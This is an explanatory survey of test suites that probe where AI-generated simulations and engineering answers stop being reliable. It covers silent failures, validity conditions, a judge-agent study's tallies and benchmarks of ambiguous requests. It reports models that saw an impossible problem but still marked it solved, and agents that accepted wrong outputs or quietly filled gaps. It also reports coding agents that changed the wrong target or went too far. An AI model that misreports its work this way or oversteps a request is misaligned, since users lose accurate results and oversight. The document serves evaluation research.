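# Test suites that probe where AI-generated technical work stops being reliable

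## What is the validity boundary of AI-generated technical work?

AI systems now write simulation code, engineering calculations, data analyses and proofs, often from a request in plain English. Any such system handles some requests reliably and others unreliably. Boundary testing means placing test inputs at the boundary between the two and recording what the system does with them. It needs its own method because a result from beyond the boundary often looks as good as one from inside it.

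*Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes several real runs in which a language model set up the wrong physical problem. In one, the user asked for convective cooling on the right-hand side of a heat-conduction problem. Under convective cooling, a surface loses heat at a rate proportional to how much warmer it is than its surroundings, so the surface temperature has to be calculated. The model instead fixed the surface at the temperature of the surroundings. The code ran in MOOSE, an open-source platform for physical simulation, and converged without an error, but the smooth temperature field it produced was wrong by about 80 K near the cooled side. In another run, the user wanted to simulate the heating of a steel rod over time, but the model left out the time term, so the program computed only the final steady state.

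Song and colleagues had three models from early 2026 write MOOSE inputs for 220 problems and repair them using the run-time error logs. After repair, about 40% of the 220 ran but encoded the wrong physics. The criterion for running was lenient, since a file passed if the solve started before the first error or if no error appeared within two seconds. Repairing code only to make it run can also introduce wrong physics. When a block referred to an undefined quantity, a common fix was to delete the block, which also removed a term of the governing equation.

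In boundary testing, technical work is work whose result someone can check against a stated tolerance. The oracle is whatever decides the check, which can be a reference solution, a second solver, a physical law or an expert. A silent failure is a wrong result delivered without warning the user. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) contrasts silent errors with loud ones. Setting a simulation of atoms to 3000 K when the user asked for 300 K is a loud error because the output is obviously unphysical. Advancing the same simulation in steps of 3 femtoseconds is a silent error because it corrupts the thermodynamics without causing a crash.

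Whether a failure gets noticed depends partly on who checks the work. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) uses "false summit" for a simulation that looks right to users below a certain level of expertise but has errors that users above that level can see. The AI system is not a dependable judge either. In *PRBench* (2026), where AI agents tried to reproduce published physics papers, agents typically accepted wrong outputs as valid if there was no run-time error.

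The validity boundary is the edge of the set of inputs for which a user can rely on a system's output to meet a stated tolerance. A boundary case is a test input on or near that edge, on either side. Because the boundary depends on the tolerance, it moves inward when the user asks for more accuracy, even if the system stays the same.

### Four conditions for a reliable answer

*A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Chengshuai Yang, March 2026) sets out four conditions, S1 to S4, that a problem must meet before any automated system can guarantee an answer within a given error. Yang is the sole founder of the company that develops the system tested in the paper, so the reported performance figures warrant caution, but the conditions rest on classical mathematics.

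S1 requires that someone can specify the problem completely by giving six items: the region, the governing equations, the boundary conditions, the initial conditions, the quantity wanted and the tolerance. "Solve the wave equation", one of fifty inputs that Yang wrote to probe the boundary, fails S1. It gives no region, initial conditions or boundary conditions, so infinitely many waves satisfy it.

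S2 requires stability, which is part of the mathematician Jacques Hadamard's definition of a well-posed problem. Such a problem has a unique solution that changes continuously with the data, and Yang adds that one must be able to compute how strongly it changes. Working out a rod's past temperature from its present one fails S2 because heat flow smooths out fine detail. On a rod of length $L$ with thermal diffusivity $\kappa$, the component of the temperature with $n$ half-waves shrinks over a time $t$ by the factor $e^{-\kappa \pi^2 n^2 t/L^2}$. Computing the past temperature divides any measurement error in that component by the same factor. If $\kappa\pi^2 t/L^2 = 0.1$, an error in the first component grows by about 11%, and an error in the tenth grows about 22,000 times. Since $n$ has no upper limit, even a tiny measurement error can cause an arbitrarily large error in the result.

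S3 requires that finite calculations can approximate the solution, with an error that shrinks to zero at a computable rate as the resolution becomes finer. Yang's example of a problem that fails S3 is determining whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. A program still running after a billion steps may stop at the next one, so running it longer never gives an approximate answer. Engineers will seldom meet a problem that fails S3 in this strict sense.

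S4 requires a certificate, meaning that some procedure must take the computed result and produce, in finite time, a proven upper bound on the error that is no larger than the tolerance. S4 is hard to meet for a slender column loaded almost to the point of buckling, and this case also shows how a result can be computable without being certifiable.

Suppose the column starts with a slight bow. A compressive load $P$ multiplies the bow by $1/(1 - P/P_c)$, where $P_c$ is the buckling load. The simulation's mesh represents the initial bow to within 0.01 mm, and the user wants the deflection to within 1 mm. At half the buckling load, the mesh error at most doubles, to 0.02 mm, and the result is easy to certify. At 99.9% of the buckling load, the same error can grow to 10 mm. The program still outputs a deflection, computed the same way. That deflection may be right to a tenth of a millimetre, but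 nothing in the calculation can prove it.

A finer mesh would restore the proof. Yang's own derivation relies on this, using a resolution fine enough to offset any finite amplification. The bound becomes infinite only at the critical value itself, so just short of that value the only limit is the computing budget. Yang's statement that no automated system can give guarantees in the whole region around such a point is stronger than the derivation supports, though the difference may not matter much for a user with a fixed budget.

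### The problem, the method and the system

A wrong answer near the edge can come from the problem, from the method or from the AI system, and these have separate boundaries.

One validity boundary lies in the problem itself, because some problems have no valid answer. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved*, Yang and Wang (October 2026) gave 14 models pairs of mechanics problems, each with a solvable version and an impossible one. One impossible problem loads a two-span beam beyond the point of collapse and then asks about its condition under that load. No solver can answer this, so the right response is to reject the request.

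Beyond a method's boundary, an answer exists but the chosen solver cannot reach it. In one of Chengshuai Yang's test problems, the ignition of methane in air, the fastest reactions run about $10^{10}$ times faster than the slowest. The simplest time-stepping method becomes unstable unless each step is shorter than twice the fastest time scale, so it needs about five billion steps to follow the slowest reaction over one of its own time scales. An implicit method, which solves an equation for the next state at each step, avoids that limit. Yang counts the simple method's failure as a violation of S3, but S3 as defined requires only that some convergent scheme exist. One does here, so the failure comes from the choice of method.

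A method can also be sound for one output and useless for another. Yang and Wang include a curved strip, clamped at both ends, that snaps through when pressed in the middle. A textbook shortcut that assumes the strip deforms in only one pattern predicts the snapping force to within 0.3%, but its value for the bending moment at the clamp is off by 68%.

A problem lies beyond the boundary of the system when it has an answer and adequate methods exist for finding it, but a particular AI system still fails. Yang and Wang checked the answer to each of their problems with two independent solvers, which had to agree to one part in a million. On the 25 harder solvable problems, GPT-6-Astra was right every time in three runs, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 was never right. That difference comes from the models and the software around them. The cooling example is also a failure of this kind, since the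 problem was well-posed and MOOSE has a standard way to express convective cooling.

A system's validity boundary can also change over time. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of 30 impossible problems in three runs, but only 12 of 30 in a new run that began about a day later with the same prompts. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the provider had changed the model or whether its answers vary that much anyway.

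### Why accuracy on ordinary tasks says little

If 10 of the 500 tasks in a benchmark lie near the validity boundary, a system that fails all ten can still score 98%. Its users may have a larger share of tasks near the boundary than the benchmark does, because good design tends to push towards limits. For example, an engineer who wants a lighter column removes material until the column is only just strong enough.

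In Chengshuai Yang's tests with the checking stage switched off, the system solved 14 of 18 textbook tasks (78%), 17 of 30 standard research tasks (57%) and 7 of 24 tasks near the boundary (29%). The tasks near the boundary were also harder in other ways, with more interacting physics, so the drop reflects both closeness to the boundary and general difficulty. It is unclear which model the figures describe, because it is given as Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the main text and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the supplement.

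Yang and Wang make a cleaner comparison by scoring solving and rejecting separately. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of the 25 harder problems and rejected 28 of the 30 impossible ones. Opus 4.8 solved 19 of the 25 but rejected only 7 of the 30. A buyer who looked at solving accuracy alone would have picked Opus 4.8, which is far more likely to return numbers for a structure that cannot stand. Four models solved all 52 standard problems in the easier set, so that set can no longer be used to compare them.

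Across all 14 models, rankings by accuracy and by rejection of flawed problems agree fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.70. But the five models that solved between 13 and 19 of the harder problems rejected anywhere from 3 to 28 of the 30 flawed ones. Some of this gap reflects what models report more than what they understand. In 8 of its 23 misses, Opus 4.8 pointed out the flaw but still marked the problem as solved.

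### Older roots in software and simulation

Software testers have long known that faults cluster at the edges of input ranges. If a form accepts whole numbers from 1 to 100, boundary-value testing tries 1, 2, 99 and 100, and robustness testing adds 0 and 101 to see whether the program rejects them cleanly. The form's specification gives these limits, but in technical work the limits often depend on the physics or the mathematics, and the tester has to find them before testing around them.

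Simulation has a closer precedent in verification and validation. Verification asks whether a program solves its equations correctly, and validation asks whether those equations describe the real world well enough for the purpose. Blattnig, Luckring and colleagues point out in *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations* that software engineers use the two words differently. The current version of that standard (NASA, 2024) defines a domain of verification and a domain of validation, the regions of input for which each question has a satisfactory answer. It also defines the limits of a simulation, the widest range over which it produces results at all. Silent failures occur within those limits but outside the domains, where the program still runs but nobody has shown that it is right.

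NASA wrote the standard after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. Blattnig and colleagues recount that engineers assessed a foam strike during the flight with Crater, a program for estimating impact damage to the shuttle's tiles. The foam was 400 times larger than the inputs used to validate the program. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile itself, but the engineers discounted the prediction because the program had always overestimated damage in tests with small projectiles. Those tests were within the validated range, and nobody knew how far off Crater might be outside it, or in which direction. The fatal breach was in the wing's leading edge, not the tiles, but the investigators still criticised the Crater analysis.

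Crater was a single program, so engineers could map its valid range over years. An AI system may write a new program for every request, which leaves no fixed tool to validate, so the tester has to examine the AI system itself. Song and colleagues add that ordinary verification and validation assume the input file already contains the intended equations, which was not true in the cooling example.

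### What a boundary test records

A boundary test gives each case one of four outcomes:

- Correct: the system solves a solvable case within tolerance at the first attempt.
- Redesigned: the system changes its specification or method, or repairs the problem, before it answers.
- Rejected: the system declines to give a result, which is right for an impossible case and a false alarm for a solvable one.
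- Missed: a wrong or meaningless result passes as valid.

A boundary case is an honest request chosen because the answer is likely to be wrong. Testers often call such inputs adversarial, but in safety red-teaming that word describes inputs meant to provoke harmful or forbidden output, as in Google's *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI*.

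## What does a complete boundary test look like?

Chengshuai Yang (March 2026) wrote 50 inputs to test the limits of one AI simulation system, recorded the outcomes, and compared failure rates with the system's checking stage on and off. The suite is small and several of its figures contradict each other, but Yang lists the outcomes in enough detail for a reader to count them again.

### The system under test

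The system turns a plain-English request into a simulation. A language model acts as the planner and writes a specification with the six items that condition S1 requires. A judge checks the specification, and an executor runs the simulation.

A specification must pass the judge's five gates before any code runs. The first three check that the units agree, that the boundary and initial conditions are compatible, and that the problem is well-posed and the method stable. The other two check what type of problem it is and how much computing it needs. (Another passage in the paper lists a different five, with no gate for how much computing the problem needs.) After the run, an audit tests whether quantities such as mass are conserved, whether values stay within physical limits, and whether the solution has the right symmetry. It also checks how closely the solution satisfies its own equations.

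When a gate fails, the judge either sends the specification back to the planner, up to three times, or rejects the request and names the violated condition. Yang describes a methane ignition run using GPT-4-Turbo in which this loop only partly worked. The planner first chose the simplest time-stepping method, which is unstable for reactions that fast, and the judge rejected it. The planner then chose a suitable solver but set its tolerance too loosely, and the result was off by 18%, above the 10% limit.

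It is unclear whether the judge is a fixed program. In one part of the supplement, Yang calls the judge's checks deterministic and independent of the language model, but in another, Yang describes the same language model driving the planner, the judge and the executor. This matters for testing because fixed rules give the same verdict every time and a language model may not.

### The 50 inputs

Yang words 15 of the inputs individually and describes the other 35 only in groups of five. Adding up the entries gives this tally:

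| Outcome | Ambiguous requests | Subtle boundary issues | Small average error, wrong behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8 | 7 | – |
| Redesigned | 10 | – | – |
| Sent to a human | 2 | – | – |
| Rejected | – | 10 | – |
| Accepted by the judge | – | 3 | – |
| Caught by the audit | – | – | 7 |
| Missed by the audit | – | – | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 10 |

The ambiguous requests omit or blur something the planner needs. "Large Reynolds number flow past cylinder" gives no value for the Reynolds number, the ratio of inertia to viscous friction in a flow. The wake behind a cylinder changes from steady to a regular train of vortices at a Reynolds number of about 50 and starts to become turbulent at a few hundred, so "large" covers several different flows. "k = 0.1, solve diffusion" doesn't specify whether k is a conductivity or a rate. "Heat transfer in a room" omits the room's shape and materials.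 The system redesigned all three, along with "Solve the wave equation", and Yang scores each as correct. A request about gas dynamics in the "Knudsen regime" went to a human after the system misread the term. It refers to gas so thin that its molecules hit the walls more often than they hit each other.

Some of these results are correct only in a loose sense. Solving "heat transfer in a room" requires making up the details of the room, and a flawless calculation for that room may be useless to someone who had a real one in mind. Yang does not explain where the planner got the missing values or whether a user confirmed them. The same doubt applies to four inputs that the system got right without a redesign, even though they came from a group with missing regions, missing parameters or ambiguous notation. Another four came from a group that includes contradictory boundary conditions. A problem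 with contradictory conditions has no solution, so the right response is to reject or repair it. The one input in that group that went to a human may have been the contradictory one, but the entry is not detailed enough to tell.

In the subtle boundary cases, the flaw lies in the mathematics or physics of the problem. The system rejected a heat equation with no starting temperature. It also rejected a request to predict which slit a photon passes through, since quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for a single photon. Another rejected input was a near-resonance case of the Helmholtz equation, which describes steady vibration at one frequency. At exact resonance, without damping, the response has no finite value. Slightly away from resonance, a solution exists. If the driving frequency is 0.1% below the natural one, the response is about 500 times what a steady push would produce, which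 is large but computable. Whether the system was right to reject the input therefore depends on how close the input was to resonance and on the tolerance, and Yang gives neither.

Yang marks those three rejections as correct but does not mark the other seven. Some of the seven may be false alarms, since they come from groups of ill-conditioned, degenerate and near-critical problems. A companion paper on imaging, *Designing Any Imaging System from Natural Language* (Yang, 2026), uses a better design. It tests a similar judge on 75 valid and 75 ill-posed cases, so it can detect both wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances. The judge made three errors of each kind, and half of the six involved values only 1% to 5% outside the permitted range.

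The heat equation problem also shows why a tester should decide on the expected response before the run. Like "Solve the wave equation", it lacked a starting state. The system rejected one problem and supplied the missing state in the other, and both responses count as successes.

Three of the subtle cases got past the judge. One was an elastic solid with a Poisson's ratio of 0.4999. Poisson's ratio measures how much a material narrows when stretched, and at 0.5 a material cannot change its volume at all. At 0.4999 it resists compression about 5,000 times as strongly as it resists shear, compared with about twice for steel. A simulation divides the solid into small elements, and the simplest kind can hardly deform without changing volume. These elements therefore become far too stiff, an error called volumetric locking, and the simulated part barely moves. The problem is well-posed and engineers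 have elements designed for it, so the right response was to change the method. The audit flagged the result. The executor caught the second case, a reaction–diffusion problem involving a ratio of $10^{12}$. Yang does not say what happened to the third.

The last ten inputs concern results with a small average error but the wrong behaviour. Yang measures average error with the $L^2$ norm, which is essentially a root-mean-square. If a solution is off by 100% across one ten-thousandth of the region and exact elsewhere, its root-mean-square error is only 1%. A simulation can therefore miss a boundary layer, the thin zone near a wall where a flow slows down, and still have a small average error.

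The audit did well when a result broke a known rule. It caught a new peak in a diffusion solution, which has to be an error because diffusion smooths things out, and a negative chemical concentration, which is impossible. It also caught a smoothed-out shock wave that violated the entropy condition, the rule that separates physically possible shocks from impossible ones.

It missed results that break no such rule. In a buckling problem, the program returned a symmetric solution when the real structure would have lost its symmetry. A perfectly straight column above its buckling load still satisfies the equations of equilibrium exactly and would pass a symmetry test, but the slightest disturbance makes it bow to one side. In a flow problem near a critical Reynolds number, the program followed the wrong branch of the solution. Yang proposed several detectors for such cases, such as solving again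 with slightly different parameters, but had not built them. The remaining miss was in a group of five that included conservation violations, wrong long-term states and missing boundary layers.

Several entries in this category, such as "reaction front with negative species concentrations", describe a faulty result rather than a request that might lead to one. The category therefore tests the audit more than the whole system. Yang does not explain how the faulty results arose.

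### Headline figures and the outside tasks

Yang pools the 50 inputs with 12 development problems and 72 tasks from outside scientists, for a total of 134 cases. With the judge off, 56 of them (42%) ended in silent failure. The five gates cut that to 8, and the audit cut it to 2 (1.5%). The 42% rate is believable because a manual audit in *OceanCoder* (2026) found that 52 of 100 programs written by a language model for ocean engineering were invalid.

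The final rate depends heavily on the mix of cases. Yang used the 12 development problems to design the judge, so success on them was expected. Of the outside tasks, 18 came from textbooks. The audit missed three of the ten results with wrong behaviour.

The 72 outside tasks are the best evidence in the paper. Twelve scientists from 12 institutions wrote them and graded the results against their own solutions. Yang fixed the protocol and the definition of a correct result on 15 December 2025 and ran the first task on 8 January 2026, though the public registration came only after the tests. The system solved 64 tasks (89%) with the judge on and 38 (53%) with it off. On the 24 tasks nearest the boundary, the judge raised the number solved from 7 to 19.

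The system did not solve eight of the 72 tasks. It correctly rejected three as ill-posed, rejected two whose ambiguous wording the scientist could have fixed, ran out of memory on two, and gave a wrong answer to one. A boundary test should count correct rejections as successes, and by that measure the system handled 67 of the 72 tasks properly (93%).

Five more scientists posed one problem each with no guidance on format, and four judged the result correct. One of those four, for gas falling onto a compact star or black hole, matched the standard formula to within 0.3% but left out relativistic corrections. The scientist had not asked for them, so whether the omission counts as a failure is debatable.

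Yang also removed the judge's checks one at a time and repeated the outside tasks:

| Check removed | Tasks solved, of 72 | Tasks also passing the quality standard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 58 |
| Well-posedness and stability | 50 | 44 |
| Boundary and initial conditions | 56 | 48 |
| Units | 60 | 52 |
| Problem type | 62 | 56 |
| Computing cost | 64 | 54 |
| Audit after the run | 64 | 52 |
| All | 38 | 28 |

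Removing each gate on its own reduced the number of solved tasks by 28 in total (14 + 8 + 4 + 2), close to the 26 lost when Yang removed all the gates together. If the gates had caught the same errors, removing them all would have lost far more tasks than the sum of the separate losses. Each gate therefore seems to catch errors that the others would let through, so a bug in one would probably go unnoticed. Yang doesn't report the same test for the 50 boundary inputs, so we don't know which check matters most there.

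### Where the figures disagree

The two remaining silent failures in the headline figure are the buckling problem and the flow near a critical Reynolds number. The full list includes a third failure that the audit missed, which makes 3 of 134 (2.2%). If the accepted input whose outcome isn't stated and the wrong answer among the outside tasks also got through without a warning, the total would be five (3.7%), still a large improvement on 56.

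The figure of 8 failures left after the gates is harder to defend. All ten results with wrong behaviour had passed the gates, since only the audit was left to catch them. Among the outside tasks, switching off the audit let through six more bad results. That makes 16, twice the reported number, without counting any of the three subtle cases the judge accepted.

The main text also differs from the list on what happened to the inputs. It reports that the judge wrongly accepted two of the subtle cases, while the list reports three. It also reports that the planner wrote wrong equations for 4 of the 20 ambiguous requests, while the list reports that 12 needed a redesign or a human. Both counts can be right if the other eight were only missing information. But Yang writes in one place that the judge caught all four wrong specifications, and in another that it catches 75% of them and leaves an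 error rate of 5%. The 75% appears to come from the three that the planner corrected. The fourth went to a human for clarification, so it was not an undetected error.

A more serious puzzle is that, with the judge off, the 50 boundary inputs designed to break the system broke it less often than the tasks scientists brought. Yang does not report the failure rate for the boundary inputs, but it can be found by subtraction. Of the 56 silent failures without the judge, 5 came from the 12 development problems and 34 from the 72 outside tasks. That leaves 17 for the boundary inputs, a rate of 34%. The outside tasks failed at a rate of 47%, and the 24 nearest the boundary at 71%.

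The subtraction assumes that every outside task that failed did so silently. If some ended in a visible error, such as running out of memory, more of the 56 belong to the boundary inputs. Four visible errors would make the two rates equal, but a suite aimed at the boundary should have a much higher rate than ordinary tasks.

The list of outcomes also suggests a number higher than 17. In 35 of the 50 cases, the system redesigned, referred or rejected the request, the judge accepted a doubtful request, or the result behaved wrongly. One can get 17 by counting only the planner's 4 wrong specifications, the 3 accepted inputs and the 10 results with wrong behaviour, and excluding the rejected problems because they have no right answer to compare with. But Yang doesn't give this breakdown, and it would mean the gates left 13 failures in this suite alone, while the headline figure is 8 across all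 134 cases.

Neither of the two language models the paper names fits the task dates easily. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet as retired on 28 October 2025, more than two months before the first outside task, although some partner clouds set their own dates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is dated 17 February 2026, nearly six weeks after that task. Later tasks could have used the newer model, but the benchmark would then mix two models. In the imaging paper from the same month, Yang names a third model, Claude Sonnet 4, for a system with the same three-part design. A better planner makes fewer errors for the judge to catch, so the 42% might be much lower with one model than with another.

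### The author's stake in the result

Yang, the paper's only author and the founder of the company behind the system, acknowledges a financial stake in the technology and lists four safeguards. A coordinator with no ties to the company collected the 72 outside tasks, held them until the tests began and verified when the protocol was fixed. The 12 scientists who wrote and judged those tasks also had no ties to the company. Three researchers at US universities repeated the 12 development problems on their own hardware. Yang also promises a public archive of the code, the data and the language model's logs.

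These safeguards make the results on the outside tasks more credible but do much less for the rest. The three researchers received finished specifications for problems that had shaped the judge's design, so their runs are weak evidence of how the planner handles an unclear request. The 50 boundary inputs came from Yang, and neither the researchers nor the coordinator had any part in them, so the archive is the only safeguard that covers them. According to the supplement, the archive includes the logs of all 50, which would let an outsider settle most of the contradictions above, but the March version of the paper gives no identifier for finding it.

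## How are ambiguous and incomplete requests written?

An underspecified request omits information that the task needs or states it ambiguously. "k = 0.1, solve diffusion", from Chengshuai Yang's fifty-input suite, does both. It leaves k unexplained and gives no region, starting state or quantity to find. If a system answers badly, a tester can't tell which gap was responsible. The request also wasn't derived from a complete problem, so there is no reference answer to compare with.

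A tester can avoid both difficulties by first writing a complete problem with a known answer, then removing or blurring one item. In *AppWorld-UL*, Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) made 516 tasks for AI assistants by altering solvable ones. In one example, a request to return a Nike shirt bought on 15 January became "return the shirt I bought last week", in an account with several recent shirt purchases. The tester can still grade against the original answer, and knows exactly which question a careful assistant should ask.

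### One diffusion problem, four answers

A complete version of the diffusion request might read:

> A plastic sheet 20 mm thick starts at 100 °C throughout. From time zero, both faces stay at 0 °C. The plastic has a thermal conductivity of 0.1 W/(m·K) and a heat capacity of 2 MJ/(m³·K). Find the temperature midway between the faces after 10 minutes, to within 1 °C.

By ten minutes, the temperature in the middle is very nearly

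$$T = 100 \cdot \frac{4}{\pi}\, e^{-\pi^2 \alpha t / L^2},$$

where $L$ is the thickness and $\alpha$ is the diffusivity, which equals the conductivity divided by the heat capacity. Here $\alpha$ is 0.05 mm²/s and the answer is 60.7 °C.

To blur one item, the tester replaces the conductivity with a bare "k = 0.1" and moves the heat capacity to a data sheet. At least four readings are now possible:

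| Reading of k = 0.1 | Diffusivity (mm²/s) | After 10 minutes | After 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductivity in W/(m·K) | 0.050 | 60.7 °C | 0.0 °C |
| Rate per minute at which the temperature decays | 0.068 | 46.8 °C | 0.0 °C |
| Conductivity in Btu/(h·ft·°F) | 0.087 | 35.4 °C | 0.0 °C |
| Diffusivity in mm²/s | 0.100 | 29.0 °C | 0.0 °C |

All four describe an ordinary plastic, so physical plausibility doesn't rule any of them out. *Agentic Scientific Simulation* (2026) argues more generally that different ways of filling the gaps in a description can each give valid physics but a different scientific result.

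The last column gives the harmless variant, which is worded just as vaguely, but after three hours the sheet has cooled completely under every reading of k. With a tolerance of 1 °C, the meaning of k matters only between about one minute and about 66 minutes. Before that, the middle of the sheet has barely begun to cool, and afterwards it is within a degree of 0 °C. A suite needs both versions because a system that asks about every missing unit would look careful if tested only on the ten-minute version.

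### Checking that the gap is real

The heat capacity had to move from the request to a data sheet because including it in the request implies that k is a conductivity. A solver who knows the diffusivity doesn't need a heat capacity. The hint is much weaker on a data sheet that also lists a dozen other properties. The sheet must not list the conductivity itself, or name a grade of plastic whose conductivity the system could look up.

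Files and tools also leak information in less obvious ways. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to draft vague versions of tasks. They told it to compare each version with the original, including the request and the tools' names, descriptions, outputs and error messages. Some clues still survived. One sales-report task was meant to hide which source was authoritative, but one of its tools was still called "task_read_primary_data".

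A direct way to check that a blurred request lacks necessary information is to run it with nobody available to answer questions. When Chen and colleagues' simulated user refused to give any information, GPT-5.5 completed 12.8% of the tasks. It completed 78.1% when it had all the missing information from the start, so most of the tasks did need that information. Some of the 12.8% may be lucky guesses. In one task, the agent has to attach a workout note from an account that holds two, so a guess will be right half the time. Guesses are less likely to be right when the request has more possible readings.

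Removing information from a request can also leave unnatural wording. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that removes information from long office, coding and tool-use tasks. In one example, an instruction to centre the values in a spreadsheet became "Make sure all cell values are in their cells". Nobody would write that, and a system may react to the odd wording without detecting that anything is missing. Testers should therefore read each edited request as if it had come from a real user.

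### Deciding in advance what counts as right

When a simulation task is incomplete, a human engineer asks the client or a colleague, or makes an assumption and states it. *MarkovSim* (2026) contrasts this with AI agents that fill the gap themselves and continue without saying so. The tester can use the engineer's behaviour as the standard, but has to write down how it applies to each case before running any tests.

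For the ten-minute version, the system may ask what k means and what its units are, answer and state its reading of k where the user will see it, or give one answer per reading. An answer of 29.0 °C without a stated reading of k is a miss. An answer of 60.7 °C without one is harder to classify, because it matches the reference but may be a guess, so the tester has to record what the system wrote about k as well as the number. For the three-hour version, the system should go ahead and answer.

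The tester also prepares the reply to the expected question, such as "k is the thermal conductivity in W/(m·K)". Chen and colleagues give their simulated user a fixed list of questions and answers, and have it answer anything else with a reply such as "Please decide it yourself". The simulated user is a language model, but only 4 of the 312 replies they reviewed were wrong.

How often a system asks for clarification depends heavily on what it has been told. Pu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same 100 tasks with different notes about the user. It asked 266 questions over 300 runs when the note described a supervisor waiting to help, and 124 when it described a busy executive. The main results of *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of clarification in computational science, come from a prompt that tells the model to look for missing details and ask about them one at a time. They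 measure how well a model asks when told to, which may differ from how often it would ask unprompted. A test report should therefore include the exact instructions.

### What different gaps do to the work

Huang and colleagues compared gaps in three kinds of information across 48 practical tasks, such as setting directory permissions and transcribing audio: the goal (the result the user wants), the context (the inputs and the setting), and the constraints (what the agent may and may not do). Each task had a complete version and six vague ones, in which one kind of information was either ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in each of four harnesses, the software that supplies a model's input and carries out its tool calls. Each version ran three times in each of the 20 model-harness combinations, for a total of 20,160 runs.

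They scored completion and compliance with the constraints separately, and counted a run as a success only if it achieved both:

| Version | Completed | Complied | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
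| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

On average across the ambiguous and missing versions, unclear goals reduced completion by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints reduced completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0, so someone who checked only completion would hardly notice the problem. Unclear context also reduced completion sharply and used the most computation, probably because agents searched through possible sources.

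Both headline drops need careful interpretation. Nobody replied to the agents' questions, so a run that stopped to ask for the missing goal counted as incomplete, even though asking was sensible. Agents asked in 31.8% of the runs with a missing goal. The compliance figure has a different problem, because Huang and colleagues checked the original constraints even when the agent had no way of knowing them. In a meeting-scheduling task, the complete version forbids opening certain validation files. The version with the constraint missing replaces the ban with an instruction to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that follows this instruction breaks the hidden rule. The drop in compliance therefore partly measures the effect of a misleading instruction, and a cleaner test would remove the ban without adding a suggestion.

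*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 69 software operations tasks, such as deleting old branches of a code repository, in 32 wordings each. The wordings differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify its target, and how much damage a mistake could do. Each task's files, tools and correct action stay the same, so any change in behaviour comes from the wording.

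How the request identified the target mattered most. Among runs in which the agent acted, 9.6% hit a wrong target when the request named the target exactly, compared with 75.1% when it used a phrase that fitted several objects, such as "the old one". Signs of danger barely changed how often agents acted, which was in 65.5% of low-risk runs and 64.0% of high-risk ones. Across the five configurations, agents changed the wrong thing or went too far in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, which amounts to 27% to 46% of all runs. The models included small and older ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so the rates may not hold for current leading models.

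Agents asked for clarification more often as the target became less certain, but the rate did not rise steadily as the intended action became vaguer. Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent can list the possible targets and ask which one the user means, but has nothing specific to ask about when the intention is vague. If that is right, the gap in "k = 0.1" is easy to ask about, and a request to "check the sheet's thermal behaviour" would be a harder test.

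### Sorting gaps by their consequences

With a diffusion problem, a tester can calculate whether a gap matters. For long office or coding tasks no formula exists, and Pu and colleagues use trial runs instead. A language model first picks out pieces of information in the request and scores each from 0 to 1 on two scales. Criticality is how badly the task fails without the item, and guessability is how easily an agent could work it out. The pipeline ranks items by

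$$\text{priority} = \text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability}).$$

It then deletes the item, replaces it with a vague phrase such as "the file", or puts in a generic one such as "an appropriate colour". Agents attempt each altered task several times, and the results decide its class:

- Outcome-critical: every attempt fails.
- Divergent: some attempts succeed, and the attempts end in different states.
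- Benign: every attempt reaches the same successful result.
- New task: every attempt reaches the same result, which fails the original test but satisfies the altered request.

Pu and colleagues discard the new tasks. If the sheet problem lost the words "after 10 minutes", for example, a system could reasonably answer the request as written by returning the temperature at every moment. Their final set has 285 altered tasks.

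The classes depend on which agent made the attempts. On the coding tasks classed as outcome-critical, GPT-5.2 never succeeded without asking, but Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% in at least one of three attempts. Sonnet may have inferred what was missing from the code, or guessed well. Trial runs therefore show whether particular agents can cope with a gap, and a gap that is critical for one model can be harmless for a new one. Where a calculation is possible, as with the sheet, its result doesn't depend on the model.

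Studies also disagree on whether a test is harder when an item is deleted or when it is made vague. Pu and colleagues found vague phrases harder for Gemini 3 Flash, which succeeded on 19.2% of those tasks in at least one of several attempts, against 29.6% with the item deleted. They suggest that models tend to guess confidently and wrongly at a phrase like "the file", while missing information is easier to notice. Huang and colleagues found deletion harder for all three kinds of gap. Their ambiguous versions often left useful clues in place, and an agent that noticed missing information and asked about it got no reply. A suite should include both vague and deleted items.

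Real requests are a better guide than the tester's imagination to which details a test should remove. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, sorted the gaps in 112 vague software bug reports into six kinds, including error messages, expected behaviour and software versions. They then removed such details from clear reports, and an agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Error details had the strongest link with success, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that the details users omit most often are not the ones that help most. However, their table lists error details as missing from 65% of the reports and expected behaviour from 33%, while their discussion swaps the two figures. If the table is right, the details users omit most often are also the ones that help most, contrary to the paper's conclusion.

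### What a clarifying question is worth

Since nobody answered the agents in Huang and colleagues' runs, they had to estimate what answers would have achieved. For each run, let $J$ be 1 if it succeeded and 0 if not, and let $C$ be 1 if the agent asked for information. Let $F$ be the success rate of the same model and harness on the complete version of the same task. The estimated result is

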